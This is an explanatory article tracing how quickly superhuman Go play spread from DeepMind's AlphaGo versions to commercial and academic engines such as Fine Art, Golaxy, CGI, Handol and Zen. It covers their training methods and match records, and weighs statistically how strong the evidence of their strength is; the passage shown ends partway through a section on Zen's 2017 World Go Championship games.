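# How fast superhuman Go play spread from DeepMind to open and commercial programs

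## What did AlphaGo achieve, and what counts as superhuman Go?

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind built stronger versions until the end of 2017 and published papers on its main methods, but it released neither the programs nor their weights, the learned numbers a neural network needs to play. Anyone else who wanted an engine (a program that plays Go or chess) that strong had to build one. How long that took depends on the level of strength meant, and Go players measure strength in several ways.

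### Why Go programs were weak

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. Komi was 7.5 in the Lee Sedol match, and the half point rules out a draw.

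Go is hard for computers partly because it has so many possible games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 35^80 ≈ 10^123 move sequences for chess and 250^150 ≈ 10^360 for Go. Go positions are also harder to judge. A chess program can look some moves ahead and get a fair estimate of who is winning by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and it may take dozens of moves before it is clear whether a group of them will survive.

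Until 2006, programmers mostly wrote Go knowledge in by hand, as rules and patterns. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) rates such programs as middling amateurs. Very strong players who knew the programs' weaknesses did far better against them than that rating suggests. In 1998, they could still win after giving a program 25 to 30 handicap stones, the extra stones that the weaker side places before the game starts.

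Then the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the game with quick, mostly random moves, called a rollout, and passes the result back up the branch. Thousands of repetitions give each move an average score, and the program increasingly explores the moves that score well. A single rollout is a very poor guide to the strength of a position, but the average of many is informative, and programmers don't have to define what a good position looks like.

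Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs had reached strong amateur level. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu (a beginner) to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The commercial program Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki in 2012 with four handicap stones, and its rival Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also 9 dan, with the same handicap a year later. Without a handicap, Crazy Stone lost a five-game match to a German amateur in 2014.

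### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. A policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. This narrows the search, since most of the 250 moves are not worth considering. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It picked the human's move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The network then played games against older copies of itself, and training made the moves of the winning side more likely. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated humans. Without any look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source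 program of the time, which simulated 100,000 games for every move.

The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a single result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the results and did badly on new positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million new games through self-play, in which the program plays against itself, and taking one position from each. The training and test errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

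In play, the search walks down the tree from the current position *s*, at every step taking the move *a* that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result so far of trying the move, *P* is the probability the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40% and another 10%. After nine visits to the first move, its bonus is proportional to 0.4/10, or 0.04, while the untried move's bonus is still proportional to 0.1. Unless the first move's results are clearly better, the search tries the other move next. At the end of each walk, AlphaGo scored the new position with both the value network and a fast rollout, and averaged the two scores. When time was up, it played the move with the most visits.

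Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo beat every other program even without rollouts, using only the value network to score positions. A version that weighted the value network and rollouts equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used either alone. They also found that the policy network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play. They guessed that this was because humans choose a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore.

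### How AlphaGo Zero did without human games

Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a simpler successor in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program. AlphaGo Zero had one network with two outputs, a policy and a value. Its only input was the stones on the board, without the hand-made features of earlier versions, and it did no rollouts. It started from random play and trained only on its own games.

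The loop that made this possible has two steps. The network guides a tree search, and the search, because it looks ahead, nearly always finds a better move than the network alone would have picked. The program plays whole games in this way against itself. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value output comes closer to the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint on AlphaZero, a more general version of the same program, give the quantity that training reduces:

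$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the gap between the predicted result *v* and the real one *z*. The second is large when the network's move probabilities **p** differ from the search's probabilities **π**. The third discourages large weights *θ* so that the network does not just memorise.

Plaat reports that each round of the loop took 25,000 games, with 1,600 simulations for each move, and that three days of training produced 4.9 million games. That is just under 200 rounds and, at 150 moves a game, more than a trillion simulations. Each simulation took about one run of the network, so nearly all the computation went into generating games. A new network took over generating games only if it scored 55% against the current best. Plaat says self-play learns quickly because the opponent always matches the learner's strength,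 so the examples progress from easy to hard without anyone having to sort them.

AlphaZero dropped the 55% test, updated a single network continuously, and ran with almost the same settings on Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate games and another 64 to train on them. The Go version played 21 million games in 34 hours.

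### DeepMind's five versions

The hardware in the table is what each version used to play. What it took to train them was another and much larger matter.

| Version | Played | Announced | Paper | Result | Playing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | January 2016, *Nature* | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion, 2 dan professional | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs |
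| AlphaGo Lee | 9–15 March 2016 | Live broadcast | None of its own | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, 9 dan | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017, online; May 2017, Wuzhen | 4 January 2017 | None of its own | 60–0 against professionals online; 3–0 against Ke Jie, then ranked first | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Internal matches | 18 October 2017 | October 2017, *Nature* | After 3 days' training, 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee; after 40 days', 89–11 against Master | 4 TPUs |
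| AlphaZero | Internal matches | 5 December 2017 | December 2017, preprint | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs |

DeepMind made its results public months after achieving them. Fan Hui lost his last game to AlphaGo 110 days before the result became public, and DeepMind sent *Nature* its first manuscript on AlphaGo Zero in April 2017, half a year before publication. Other programs' lag behind DeepMind is therefore longer if measured from the games than from the announcements.

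AlphaGo's hardware needs fell quickly. AlphaGo Fan used a cluster, but the cluster version was only somewhat stronger, winning 77% of its games against a version on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Fifteen months later, Master ran on one machine and was far stronger than AlphaGo Fan. Silver and Hassabis attribute the efficiency gains to better chips at first and better algorithms later.

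### Measuring strength

The clearest test of superhuman play is an even game, without handicap stones and with normal komi, against a professional of known rank, but few such games are ever played. Time limits matter too. Lee Sedol had two hours for each game plus three one-minute overtime periods, whereas all but one of Master's online games gave the players overtime periods of only 20 or 30 seconds. Fast games favor the program because human players can panic under time pressure.

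Handicap stones can measure gaps in strength that are too wide for even games. Between amateurs, one stone makes up for about one rank. In DeepMind's 2016 tests, the single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against other programs, which shows little about how those programs differed in strength. When it gave them four stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. DeepMind later estimated that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The value output of an engine trained by self-play estimates the chance of winning under the komi of its training games, so it can mislead when the komi is different or the board starts with several extra black stones.

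The third yardstick is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected score of player A against player B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. A should score about 64%. The formula also runs backwards. AlphaZero's 60–40 over the 3-day AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, and the 89–11 of the 40-day version over Master to about 360. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with the constant *e* where the 10 stands here, which would make 100 points worth only 56%. It is probably a slip, since the 2016 paper equates 230 points with a 79% chance of winning, and only base 10 gives that.)

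The 3-day AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. That score has no exact Elo equivalent, because the formula never gives a player a 100% chance of winning, but it does support a minimum gap. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, would win a hundred games in a row about one time in twenty. AlphaGo Zero was therefore very likely at least 600 points stronger, and possibly far more.

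Elo also assumes that rating differences add up, so if A is 300 points above B and B is 300 above C, A is 600 above C. This is a tolerable approximation for programs that play each other thousands of times, but the link between programs and people is much weaker because it rests on a handful of games. In the chart that Silver and Hassabis published, Crazy Stone is at about 1,900, AlphaGo Fan at 3,100, AlphaGo Lee at 3,700, Master at 4,800 and AlphaGo Zero above 5,000. The gaps between these programs are more reliable than any line on the chart marking the best human.

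### Three levels of strength

An engine is superhuman if it can beat the best professionals in most even games. When judging the evidence that an engine meets this standard, it helps to distinguish three levels of achievement.

**Match level** means beating a top professional in a match of several even games. AlphaGo reached it in March 2016 by beating Lee Sedol 4–1. This was weaker evidence of superhuman play than the headlines suggested. A player with only a one-in-three chance of winning each game would still win at least four out of five in about one match in 22, and Lee won the fourth game after a move that AlphaGo's networks had rated as unlikely. AlphaGo's 2015 defeat of Fan Hui does not meet this level because Fan, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, was much weaker than the world's best players.

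In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, Grace (2020) dates superhuman Go to 2017. She rightly declines to infer this even from the 3–0 win over Ke Jie, since a player who wins 37% of games would sweep a three-game match one time in twenty. She relies instead on AlphaGo Zero, the October version, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version that had played Ke Jie. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, then AlphaGo Zero would beat him more than half the time. In Elo terms, an 89% win rate is a lead of about 360 points and 11% is a deficit of the same size, so the two cancel. This assumes that Elo differences add up across players, but the May version needs to win so few games against Ke Jie that the assumption hardly matters.

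**Near-unbeaten level** means losing almost no even games to top professionals over a long run. Master reached it in the first days of January 2017, with 60 wins and no losses against Ke Jie and most of the other leading players of China, Korea and Japan. A program that won 95% of such games would win 60 in a row less than one time in twenty. Grace does not use these games, though they show this level several months before the ones she does use. They were fast games, which makes them somewhat weaker evidence, but Ke Jie also lost all three slow games at Wuzhen in May.

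**Zero level** means matching AlphaGo Zero, which had two versions. The first, trained for 3 days, easily beat AlphaGo Lee but was weaker than Master. The second used a larger network, reached Master's strength after 21 days, and after 40 days was the strongest Go player described in the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaZero's 60–40 win was against the 3-day version, and Silver and colleagues note in the preprint that they did not repeat the longer training. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so no outside engine has played it. Claims of Zero level therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as results against a third program, a rating on a common scale, or a training run of similar size by the same method.

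## How did new commercial engines such as Fine Art and Golaxy reach professional strength?

On 28 January 2016, the day news of Fan Hui's defeat reached China, Yao Xing, a vice president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, messaged an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program. Yao suggested starting with chess if he did not. Thirteen months later, Tencent's program, Fine Art (*Jueyi* in Chinese), was repeatedly beating Ke Jie. Other teams in mainland China, Taiwan and South Korea built strong programs in the same years, without access to AlphaGo's code or weights.

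### Fine Art's first year

Most of the dates come from Synced, an AI news site that interviewed Liu in March 2017. Liu had no clear idea of how Go programs worked and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about them. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu still wanted more time for research, but he promised a demo within a month. The demo was ready on 4 March, five days before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began, and played at about 5 kyu, an intermediate amateur level. Tencent made the work a formal project at the end of March, which is presumably why Quartz dates the start of development to that month.

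By the end of June the program had passed amateur 6 dan and needed better opponents. Tencent found them on Fox Go, its own online Go server. The program joined in August under a pseudonym and beat a professional for the first time on the 23rd. On 4 September, under another pseudonym, it beat the professional Ko Reibun eight times in a row. (CGTN's *Chinese AI beats top Go masters* (2017) puts the secret testing in December 2016. That is when AlphaGo Master was playing incognito online, and CGTN may have mixed up the two programs.)

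Fine Art began playing under its own name on 1 November and beat Jiang Weijie, a former world champion, the next day. On 19 November it split two games with Ke Jie, and on 28 November it won five of six games against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top-ranked player. These results show professional strength but not yet superhuman strength, because two games against Ke Jie are very little evidence and a player exactly as good as Park would win at least five of six games against him about one time in nine.

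Fine Art got much stronger early in 2017. Synced reports that it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions after 14 February, and Quartz reports that it beat Ke Jie ten times in a row after a February update. On 3 March it became the first player to reach 10 dan on the Fox server. This took at least 18 wins in 20 recent games against the server's best 9 dans, according to a member called gamesorry in *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19. Ke Jie later reached the same rank, but by gamesorry's count he had lost to Fine Art thirteen times in a row.

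A player who won 79% of such games would win thirteen in a row only one time in twenty, so Fine Art's chance of beating Ke Jie in each game was probably higher than 79%. This is good evidence that the program was superhuman by March 2017, but the games took place on Tencent's server and Tencent supplied the statistics. Fine Art was not yet as dominant as Master, which won 60 games in a row. A program that wins 90% of its games would do that about once in 550 attempts.

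Two sources give different totals for Fine Art's games on Fox. Synced gives 406 wins and 128 losses up to 9 March 2017, while the timeline that gamesorry compiled from Chinese sources gives 388 wins and 121 losses up to 18 March. The later total is 25 games smaller, so the two can't be counting the same games. Synced mentions Fine Art's several accounts just before giving its total, so the larger number probably includes games under pseudonyms, and the smaller one only those under the name Fine Art. This is a guess, but it matters little because both totals give a win rate of 76%. Both also mix games by the weak versions of 2016 with games by the much stronger version of February 2017, so the 90% figure is a better guide to the program's strength in March.

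Fine Art also beat a professional, the Japanese 7 dan Ichiriki Ryo, in a public exhibition game in Tokyo on 26 March. A week earlier, it had won the UEC Cup, a Japanese tournament for Go programs. The organizers had also invited AlphaGo's team, but Yu (2017) reported that the team declined and that Fine Art's team had no plans for a match against AlphaGo.

### How Tencent trained Fine Art

Liu told Synced that Fine Art's architecture more or less followed DeepMind's *Nature* paper of January 2016. The program had a policy network, a value network and Monte Carlo tree search, and it learned from databases of human games and from games against itself.

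He claimed two improvements on the paper. His team had made the value network more accurate, and he credited this for Fine Art's good judgement of the whole board. It had also found new methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play, and these produced more useful practice games. As an example of the benefit, he said Fine Art handled *semeai* much better than many other programs. *Semeai* are capturing races, in which two groups of stones surround each other and the side that captures first saves its own group. He didn't explain the methods, though Yao promised academic papers with the innovations and details of the data.

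By Liu's account in an interview with Synced, the strong players Fine Art faced on Fox were mostly testers, and the program learned from game databases and self-play. The interviewer had asked how professionals could take part in training, since AlphaGo's ran without human intervention. Liu said that once ordinary players could no longer beat the program, his team had trouble telling how good it was and where it went wrong. Professionals reviewed its games, found the mistakes, and helped the team work out causes and remedies. Tencent also engaged Luo Xihe, a 9 dan professional, as a training partner. Tencent's publicity gave professionals a larger role, saying they had "taught" the program. Yang, in *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go*, quotes Yao saying that Fine Art differed from other laboratories' programs because it had constantly played some of the world's best players.

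The Fine Art team had 13 people, half working on the algorithm and half on applying it. They belonged to Tencent's AI Lab, which the company founded in 2016 and which had more than 50 researchers and 200 engineers by the following spring.

Liu gave no hardware figures. Fine Art had a centralised version and a distributed version, which ran on many machines, and he said the first was not far behind the second. He also said the distributed version used fewer resources than DeepMind had reported using, and concluded that Fine Art did not owe its wins to computing power. His comparison covers only the hardware used for playing, and DeepMind's cluster was so large that a program could use less and still need a lot of hardware. About training, Liu said only that Tencent's cloud computing service had generated high-quality data. Members of the Life in 19x19 forum asked twice what Fine Art ran on.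 The closest answer was a translated tweet suggesting that Tencent had invested 10 billion yen, which the member who relayed it phrased as a question.

### The two-stone games and the national team

After Tencent upgraded Fine Art on 10 January 2018, the program played 34 games against professionals, giving them two handicap stones each time, and won 30. On 17 January it beat Ke Jie in 77 moves with the same handicap. According to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*, Ke Jie conceded that Fine Art was as strong as he was with this handicap.

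A program that wins 88% of its games while giving two stones would presumably lose very few even games. January 2018 is therefore a reasonable date for when Fine Art got to the near-unbeaten level that Master had reached a year before. The evidence is indirect, and the size of the handicap is uncertain because the federation's report doesn't give the komi.

Ten months later, Li Qincheng, a Chinese 9 dan, beat Fine Art in a two-stone game under tournament conditions. He won on 21 November 2018, the day after beating Ke Jie in Tencent's own tournament. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, another Life in 19x19 thread, pointed out that a top professional playing for large prize money is a harder opponent than the average professional on Fox. Li had also drawn the program into a big fight early on, where his goal was clear and the calculation was within a human's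 reach, so Fine Art had no chance to catch up slowly through better judgement. Another forum member believed that Li had given 7.5 points of komi, which would make the real handicap closer to one stone than two.

Handicap games also put engines at a technical disadvantage. Uberdude gave the example of ELF, an open-source engine from Facebook. When ELF plays White, gives two stones and receives 7.5 points, it estimates its chance of winning at 0.4% before the first move. With an estimate so close to zero, good and bad moves get almost the same score. Fine Art's 30 wins in 34 games are more impressive if it had the same problem, but the thread's members could only guess how Tencent had dealt with it.

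On 23 April 2018 Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national Go team. On 23 April 2020 the Chinese Go Association extended the arrangement for another three years, Wang (2020) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *中国围棋队与人工智能“绝艺”再续新缘*. The program estimated players' chances of winning, analysed positions, and measured how often a player's moves matched its own. Jiang Weijie, who had lost to it in November 2016, said that the whole team now depended on AI and used Fine Art mainly to study openings. Hua Xueming, the team leader, said that it had changed how the team trained. By April 2018 Tencent had a second strong engine, PhoenixGo, which beat Fine Art at a tournament in Fuzhou that month, according to *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*.

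### Golaxy

Golaxy came from a much smaller company, Beijing Thinker Technology. Its founder, Jin Xing, entered Tsinghua University at 14, earned a doctorate in computer science there, and worked at IBM, Alibaba and Tencent. He left in 2017 and set up the company in January 2018. Its investor was NCF Group, a Beijing investment firm, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018).

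Golaxy launched in April 2018 (Sixth Tone gives 12 April), but the program behind it was at least eight months old by then. *Interview with Golaxy developer Dr. Jinxing*, a forum user's English post of an interview Jin gave in May 2019, explains in its introduction that Golaxy grew out of Shensuanzi, or Abacus, a Tsinghua University program that Beijing Thinker Technology took over. Uberdude (2017), in *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*, listed Abacus among the entrants to a tournament that August. The organisers' *Result* page for a Japanese tournament on 9 and 10 December 2017 shows it in fifth place, under Tsinghua's name. Thinker's *Golaxy Brief Introduction* dates the program's initial development to April 2018. Taken literally, this would mean that the company built a superhuman engine in under a month, since Golaxy beat Ke Jie on 27 April.

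The company's main technical claim was that Golaxy achieved more with less computation. Before the game with Ke Jie, Jin told the Chinese press that his team was looking for methods that needed fewer computing resources and training samples, and that it had improved on AlphaGo's input features, network structure and tree search (Wang, 2018, *Ke Jie to battle Chinese AI Go program*). A year later, he said Golaxy used "a few dozen GPUs" for self-play and produced 10,000 to 20,000 games a day, each of which took one to two hours.

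Jin's figures are at least consistent with one another. They imply roughly 400 to 1,700 games in progress at any moment, or tens of games on each GPU, which is plausible because a GPU can evaluate positions from many games in one batch. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero generated games about a hundred times faster. Golaxy would have needed 8 to 16 months to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its three-day run, and it could have played less than half that many between the company's founding and the game against Ke Jie. Golaxy may have had a head start from Abacus or from human games, which Jin thought should give any program a higher starting point. Even so, his figures support the claim that a program could beat the best professionals with far less self-play than DeepMind had used. But no outsider has checked them, and Jin remarked that companies kept most such data secret to avoid comparisons.

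Golaxy was also distinctive in using additional networks to estimate the score and the ownership of territory, and it pursued points and winning chances together. Jin called the resulting style "non-compromising Go". A program that maximises only its chance of winning values a 20-point win and a half-point win equally. When it is ahead, it gives up points for safety, which looks careless to human players. When it is far behind, it can barely tell good moves from bad and starts to play nonsensical moves. For the empty board, Golaxy estimated that Black had a 42% chance of winning and a deficit of 1.6 points.

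The score estimate also let Golaxy adapt to different values of komi. In March 2019 Jin entered it in a pairs event in Japan as the partner of Rui Naiwei, one of the strongest female players in history. They played Black in the semi-final and finished seven points ahead before komi. Golaxy correctly rated their chances of winning at 99%. A program that assumed a komi of 7.5 would have evaluated the same position as a half-point loss and might have lost the game by trying to catch up.

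| Golaxy's games in spring 2018 | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, before 27 April | Golaxy played White without komi | 28 wins, 2 losses |
| Ke Jie, 27 April, Fuzhou | Golaxy played Black | Ke Jie resigned after 145 moves |
| Professionals, after 27 April | Komi not stated | 40 wins, 1 loss |

The first and last rows come from Golaxy's makers. Sixth Tone repeated the 28 wins in 30 games and added that one of those wins was against Park Junghwan. The game with Ke Jie was played at a public event, and Pandaily's *Another Win for Robots* (2018) also reports that he resigned at move 145. Xie Ke, then 18, was the only professional to win in the last series. The three rows add up to 72 games, which fits the 2019 interview's count of more than 70 open games in 2018 "with few losses", though that count probably also comes from Golaxy's makers.

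Playing White without komi is a handicap. If Golaxy's estimate for the empty board assumed the usual 7.5 points, then moving first is worth about six points, and Golaxy was giving its opponents that much. This is a smaller handicap than the two stones Fine Art had been giving since January. The 40–1 record is stronger evidence if those were normal even games, because a program with an 89% chance of winning each game would do that well only about one time in twenty. If its makers reported its results honestly, Golaxy was therefore superhuman in spring 2018 and probably close to unbeaten. Jin told reporters that its play went well beyond AlphaGo's framework, but DeepMind had retired AlphaGo, so nobody could test that in a game.

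In 2018 Golaxy won 200,000 yuan for second place in one tournament and 450,000 yuan for winning another. Jin said a year later that prize money was its only income and could not support the company. By then Thinker had also released Golaxy Coaching, an app that let users play weakened versions of the program.

### Tianrang, CGI and Handol

Tianrang, from the Chinese company of the same name, entered the August 2017 tournament that included Abacus. Uberdude, who listed the entrants, said he knew little about either program. In December, Tianrang finished third at a tournament in Japan, behind Fine Art and the Japanese program DeepZenGo, and won the prize for best newcomer. This result shows that it was among the strongest programs by December 2017, but its strength against professionals is an inference because the evidence comes from games against other programs.

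CGI (short for "CGI Go Intelligence") has a much longer history, going back to 2008, when I-Chen Wu's group at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan began working on Go, at first only on the 9 by 9 board. According to the CGI Lab's own history, the program was about 2 dan in 2015. That year it took six stones against three Taiwanese professionals and still lost to two of them, a 9 dan and a 5 dan. In December 2015, a month before DeepMind published its paper, the group added a neural network that predicted moves, starting from a data set that another programmer, Detlef Schmicker, had shared. In 2016 CGI lost to the same 9 dan, Chou Chun-hsun, but it took only two stones and gave him 6.5 points of komi.

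From August 2016 the CGI group worked mainly on a value network. In August 2017 CGI was the surprise runner-up at the World AI Go Open in Ordos, Inner Mongolia. *China comes second in first World AI Go Open* (Gong and Guo) reports that most spectators thought CGI was winning the final until it blundered at move 203. CGI also finished ahead of Fine Art, though Wu told reporters that Fine Art was definitely the strongest of the top three. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition* (2017), the retired champion Kong Jie could choose a program to help him in a game against the winner. He chose CGI over Fine Art and lost. The tournament thus showed that CGI could compete with programs that beat professionals.

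Handol belongs to NHN, a South Korean game company that had run an online Go service since 1999. Asia Economy's *Korean AI 'Handol' VS Chinese AI 'Jueyi'* reports that development began early in 2017 and that version 1.0 came out that December, after ten months' work. Version 2.0 won more than 90% of its games against 1.0, and 3.0 did the same against 2.0. Each of these gains corresponds to at least 380 Elo points, but matches between versions of one program often exaggerate progress because the new version learns to exploit its predecessor's faults.

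In December 2018 and January 2019, a year after its first release, Handol beat five leading Korean professionals one after another, ending with Shin Jin-seo, who was then first in the Korean rankings. The five wins are not conclusive, because a program that won only 55% of such games would win all five one time in twenty. But Shin seemed convinced, and told Aju Business Daily that players of his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard.

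Lee Sedol chose Handol as the opponent for his retirement match in December 2019. He won the first game (Kim, 2019) after taking two handicap stones, but lost the other two.

### What the teams had in common

DeepMind's first paper described a working design that these teams could use. Fine Art followed it almost completely. CGI already had a tree search and a network for predicting moves, so it took only the paper's value network and the idea of improving the policy network by reinforcement learning. Jin said that Golaxy had borrowed AlphaGo's basic architecture, and by the time Golaxy launched he could also draw on the AlphaGo Zero paper. Aju Business Daily credits AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol with inspiring NHN's project, which is a weaker link than copying a method.

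The teams' resources varied widely. Tencent had a large laboratory and its own cloud service, and NHN was the largest game publisher in its country. Golaxy had one investor and a few dozen GPUs, and the CGI Lab names only five developers for the version that played in 2017. The small teams evidently found ways to do less self-play or to learn more from each game, but Jin still considered hardware one of the most important factors. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training would have taken 400 days with a tenth of DeepMind's computing power.

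Access to strong opponents was more evenly spread. Tencent had the professionals on Fox, and NHN had two decades of games from its own service and Korea's top players for a showcase. CGI played Taiwanese professionals at academic conferences, and Golaxy played about 70 games against professionals in its first few months. Such opponents matter to a program that learns from self-play mainly as a check on its strength. Liu's account of Fine Art suggests that this check became harder to get as the program became stronger than most of its human opponents.

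The motives were partly commercial. Tencent ran one of China's largest Go platforms, and Liu said that many people could use a good Go program there at once. China Daily's *Local tech majors mine data to develop top online games* (2017) reported that the company also planned to use the techniques to create tougher opponents in its other games. Prestige was another motive. Yang describes Tencent as racing Baidu and Alibaba in AI while Beijing urged companies on. When Handol was about to face Lee, The Korea Times (2019) wrote that the match would show how far South Korea had come in AI. Jin wanted to build a technology brand, liked the game, and found Go data easy to get. He was less interested in repeating DeepMind's result. He said it didn't need to be proven again, and that developers with enough time and resources could reach almost the same level once the AlphaGo paper was out.

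## How did the older commercial programs Zen, Crazy Stone and Leela adapt?

Zen, Crazy Stone and Leela seemed better placed than any of these newcomers because they already had a working search and years of hand-tuned Go knowledge, which Tencent's engineers lacked in January 2016. Yoji Ojima had been selling Zen in Japan since 2009, and Hideki Kato had made it run on several computers at once. Rémi Coulom, who introduced the tree search that every strong program now used, sold Crazy Stone through the Japanese company Unbalance. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian chess programmer, had written Leela, which won two medals at the 2008 Computer Olympiad.

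### Three or four stones from the professionals

The yearly Densei-sen exhibition in Japan is a good baseline. The top two programs from the UEC Cup each played a 9 dan professional under Japanese rules, with 30 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move. *Densei matches*, a page from the Dutch research institute CWI, lists the results.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Program's result |
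|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 stones | Won by 2.5 points |
| 21 March 2014 | Zen | Yoda Norimoto | 4 stones | Lost |
| 17 March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun | 4 stones | Won |
| 17 March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Cho Chikun | 3 stones | Lost |
| 23 March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi | 3 stones | Won by 4.5 points |
| 23 March 2016 | Darkforest | Kobayashi Koichi | 3 stones | Lost |

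The programs were still losing to good amateurs in even games. Franz-Josef Dickhut, the German 6 dan who had beaten Crazy Stone in 2014, also beat Zen 3–1 in 2015, according to computer-go.info, which lists games between people and programs. Before AlphaGo, people had expected to wait about ten years for a program to beat a professional without a handicap, according to the Japanese computing magazine *Joho Shori* in April 2016.

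On the day of the March 2016 games, Uberdude (2016) noted in the forum post *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p* that Zen, Crazy Stone and Facebook's Darkforest all used neural networks to select moves. He believed that none had a value network and thought that Zen's win roughly continued the pace of earlier years.

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described Darkforest, a Go program with a policy network, two months before the AlphaGo paper came out. With the network and a tree search, Darkforest reached 5 dan on the KGS server, about level with Zen, DolBaram and Crazy Stone.

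### How Zen reached professional strength

Zen's team announced a partnership with the Japanese company Dwango in March 2016 to get hardware for training neural networks. That summer Zen played five games against professionals with two handicap stones and won three. Both losses were to Chou Chun-hsun, a Taiwanese 9 dan. In the second loss, on 23 August, Zen ran on a server without a GPU and did not use a value network.

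Zen 12.1, the first version with a value network, appeared on KGS four days later, according to a member of the Life in 19x19 forum in *Codecentric Challenge 2016*. Dwango's server had two Xeon processors and four GTX Titan X graphics cards, according to another thread, *Zen19K 8d* (2016). In September Zen became the top-ranked player on KGS at 9 dan. Forum members thought it was about as strong as the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui, but the evidence in the same thread was thin. When one member asked whether the comparison had any real basis, Uberdude answered that it probably came from Zen's wins over KGS 9 dans in fast online games.

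A better test came in November, when Zen, now called DeepZenGo, played three even games against Cho Chikun, who was 60 and one of the great players of the twentieth century. The games took place on 19, 20 and 23 November, and each side had two hours and three one-minute overtime periods. Zen ran on a single machine with 44 processor cores and four newer Titan X cards, far less computing power than AlphaGo Fan's cluster. Cho won 2–1. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan, told the American Go E-Journal that in the first game Zen "played a pro level opening and middle game, but lost in the endgame."

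The Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2017* (2017), published by Japan's professional Go association, described Zen as reputedly the second-best program in the world. Fine Art probably had a better claim, since it split two games with Ke Jie on the day the match began. Still, Zen had improved a lot. At a festival in 2012, it beat the Japanese professional Ha Yongil with a four-stone handicap. At the same festival in 2016, it beat him in an even game while running on a machine with one graphics card. Both games were played at 30 seconds a move.

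### The World Go Championship and the komi problem

In March 2017, DeepZenGo played three human champions at the World Go Championship in Japan, where it was the only program. Each player had three hours plus five one-minute overtime periods, under Japanese rules with 6.5 points of komi. The program lost to Mi Yuting of China on 21 March and to Park Junghwan of South Korea on 22 March, then beat Iyama Yuta of Japan on 23 March.

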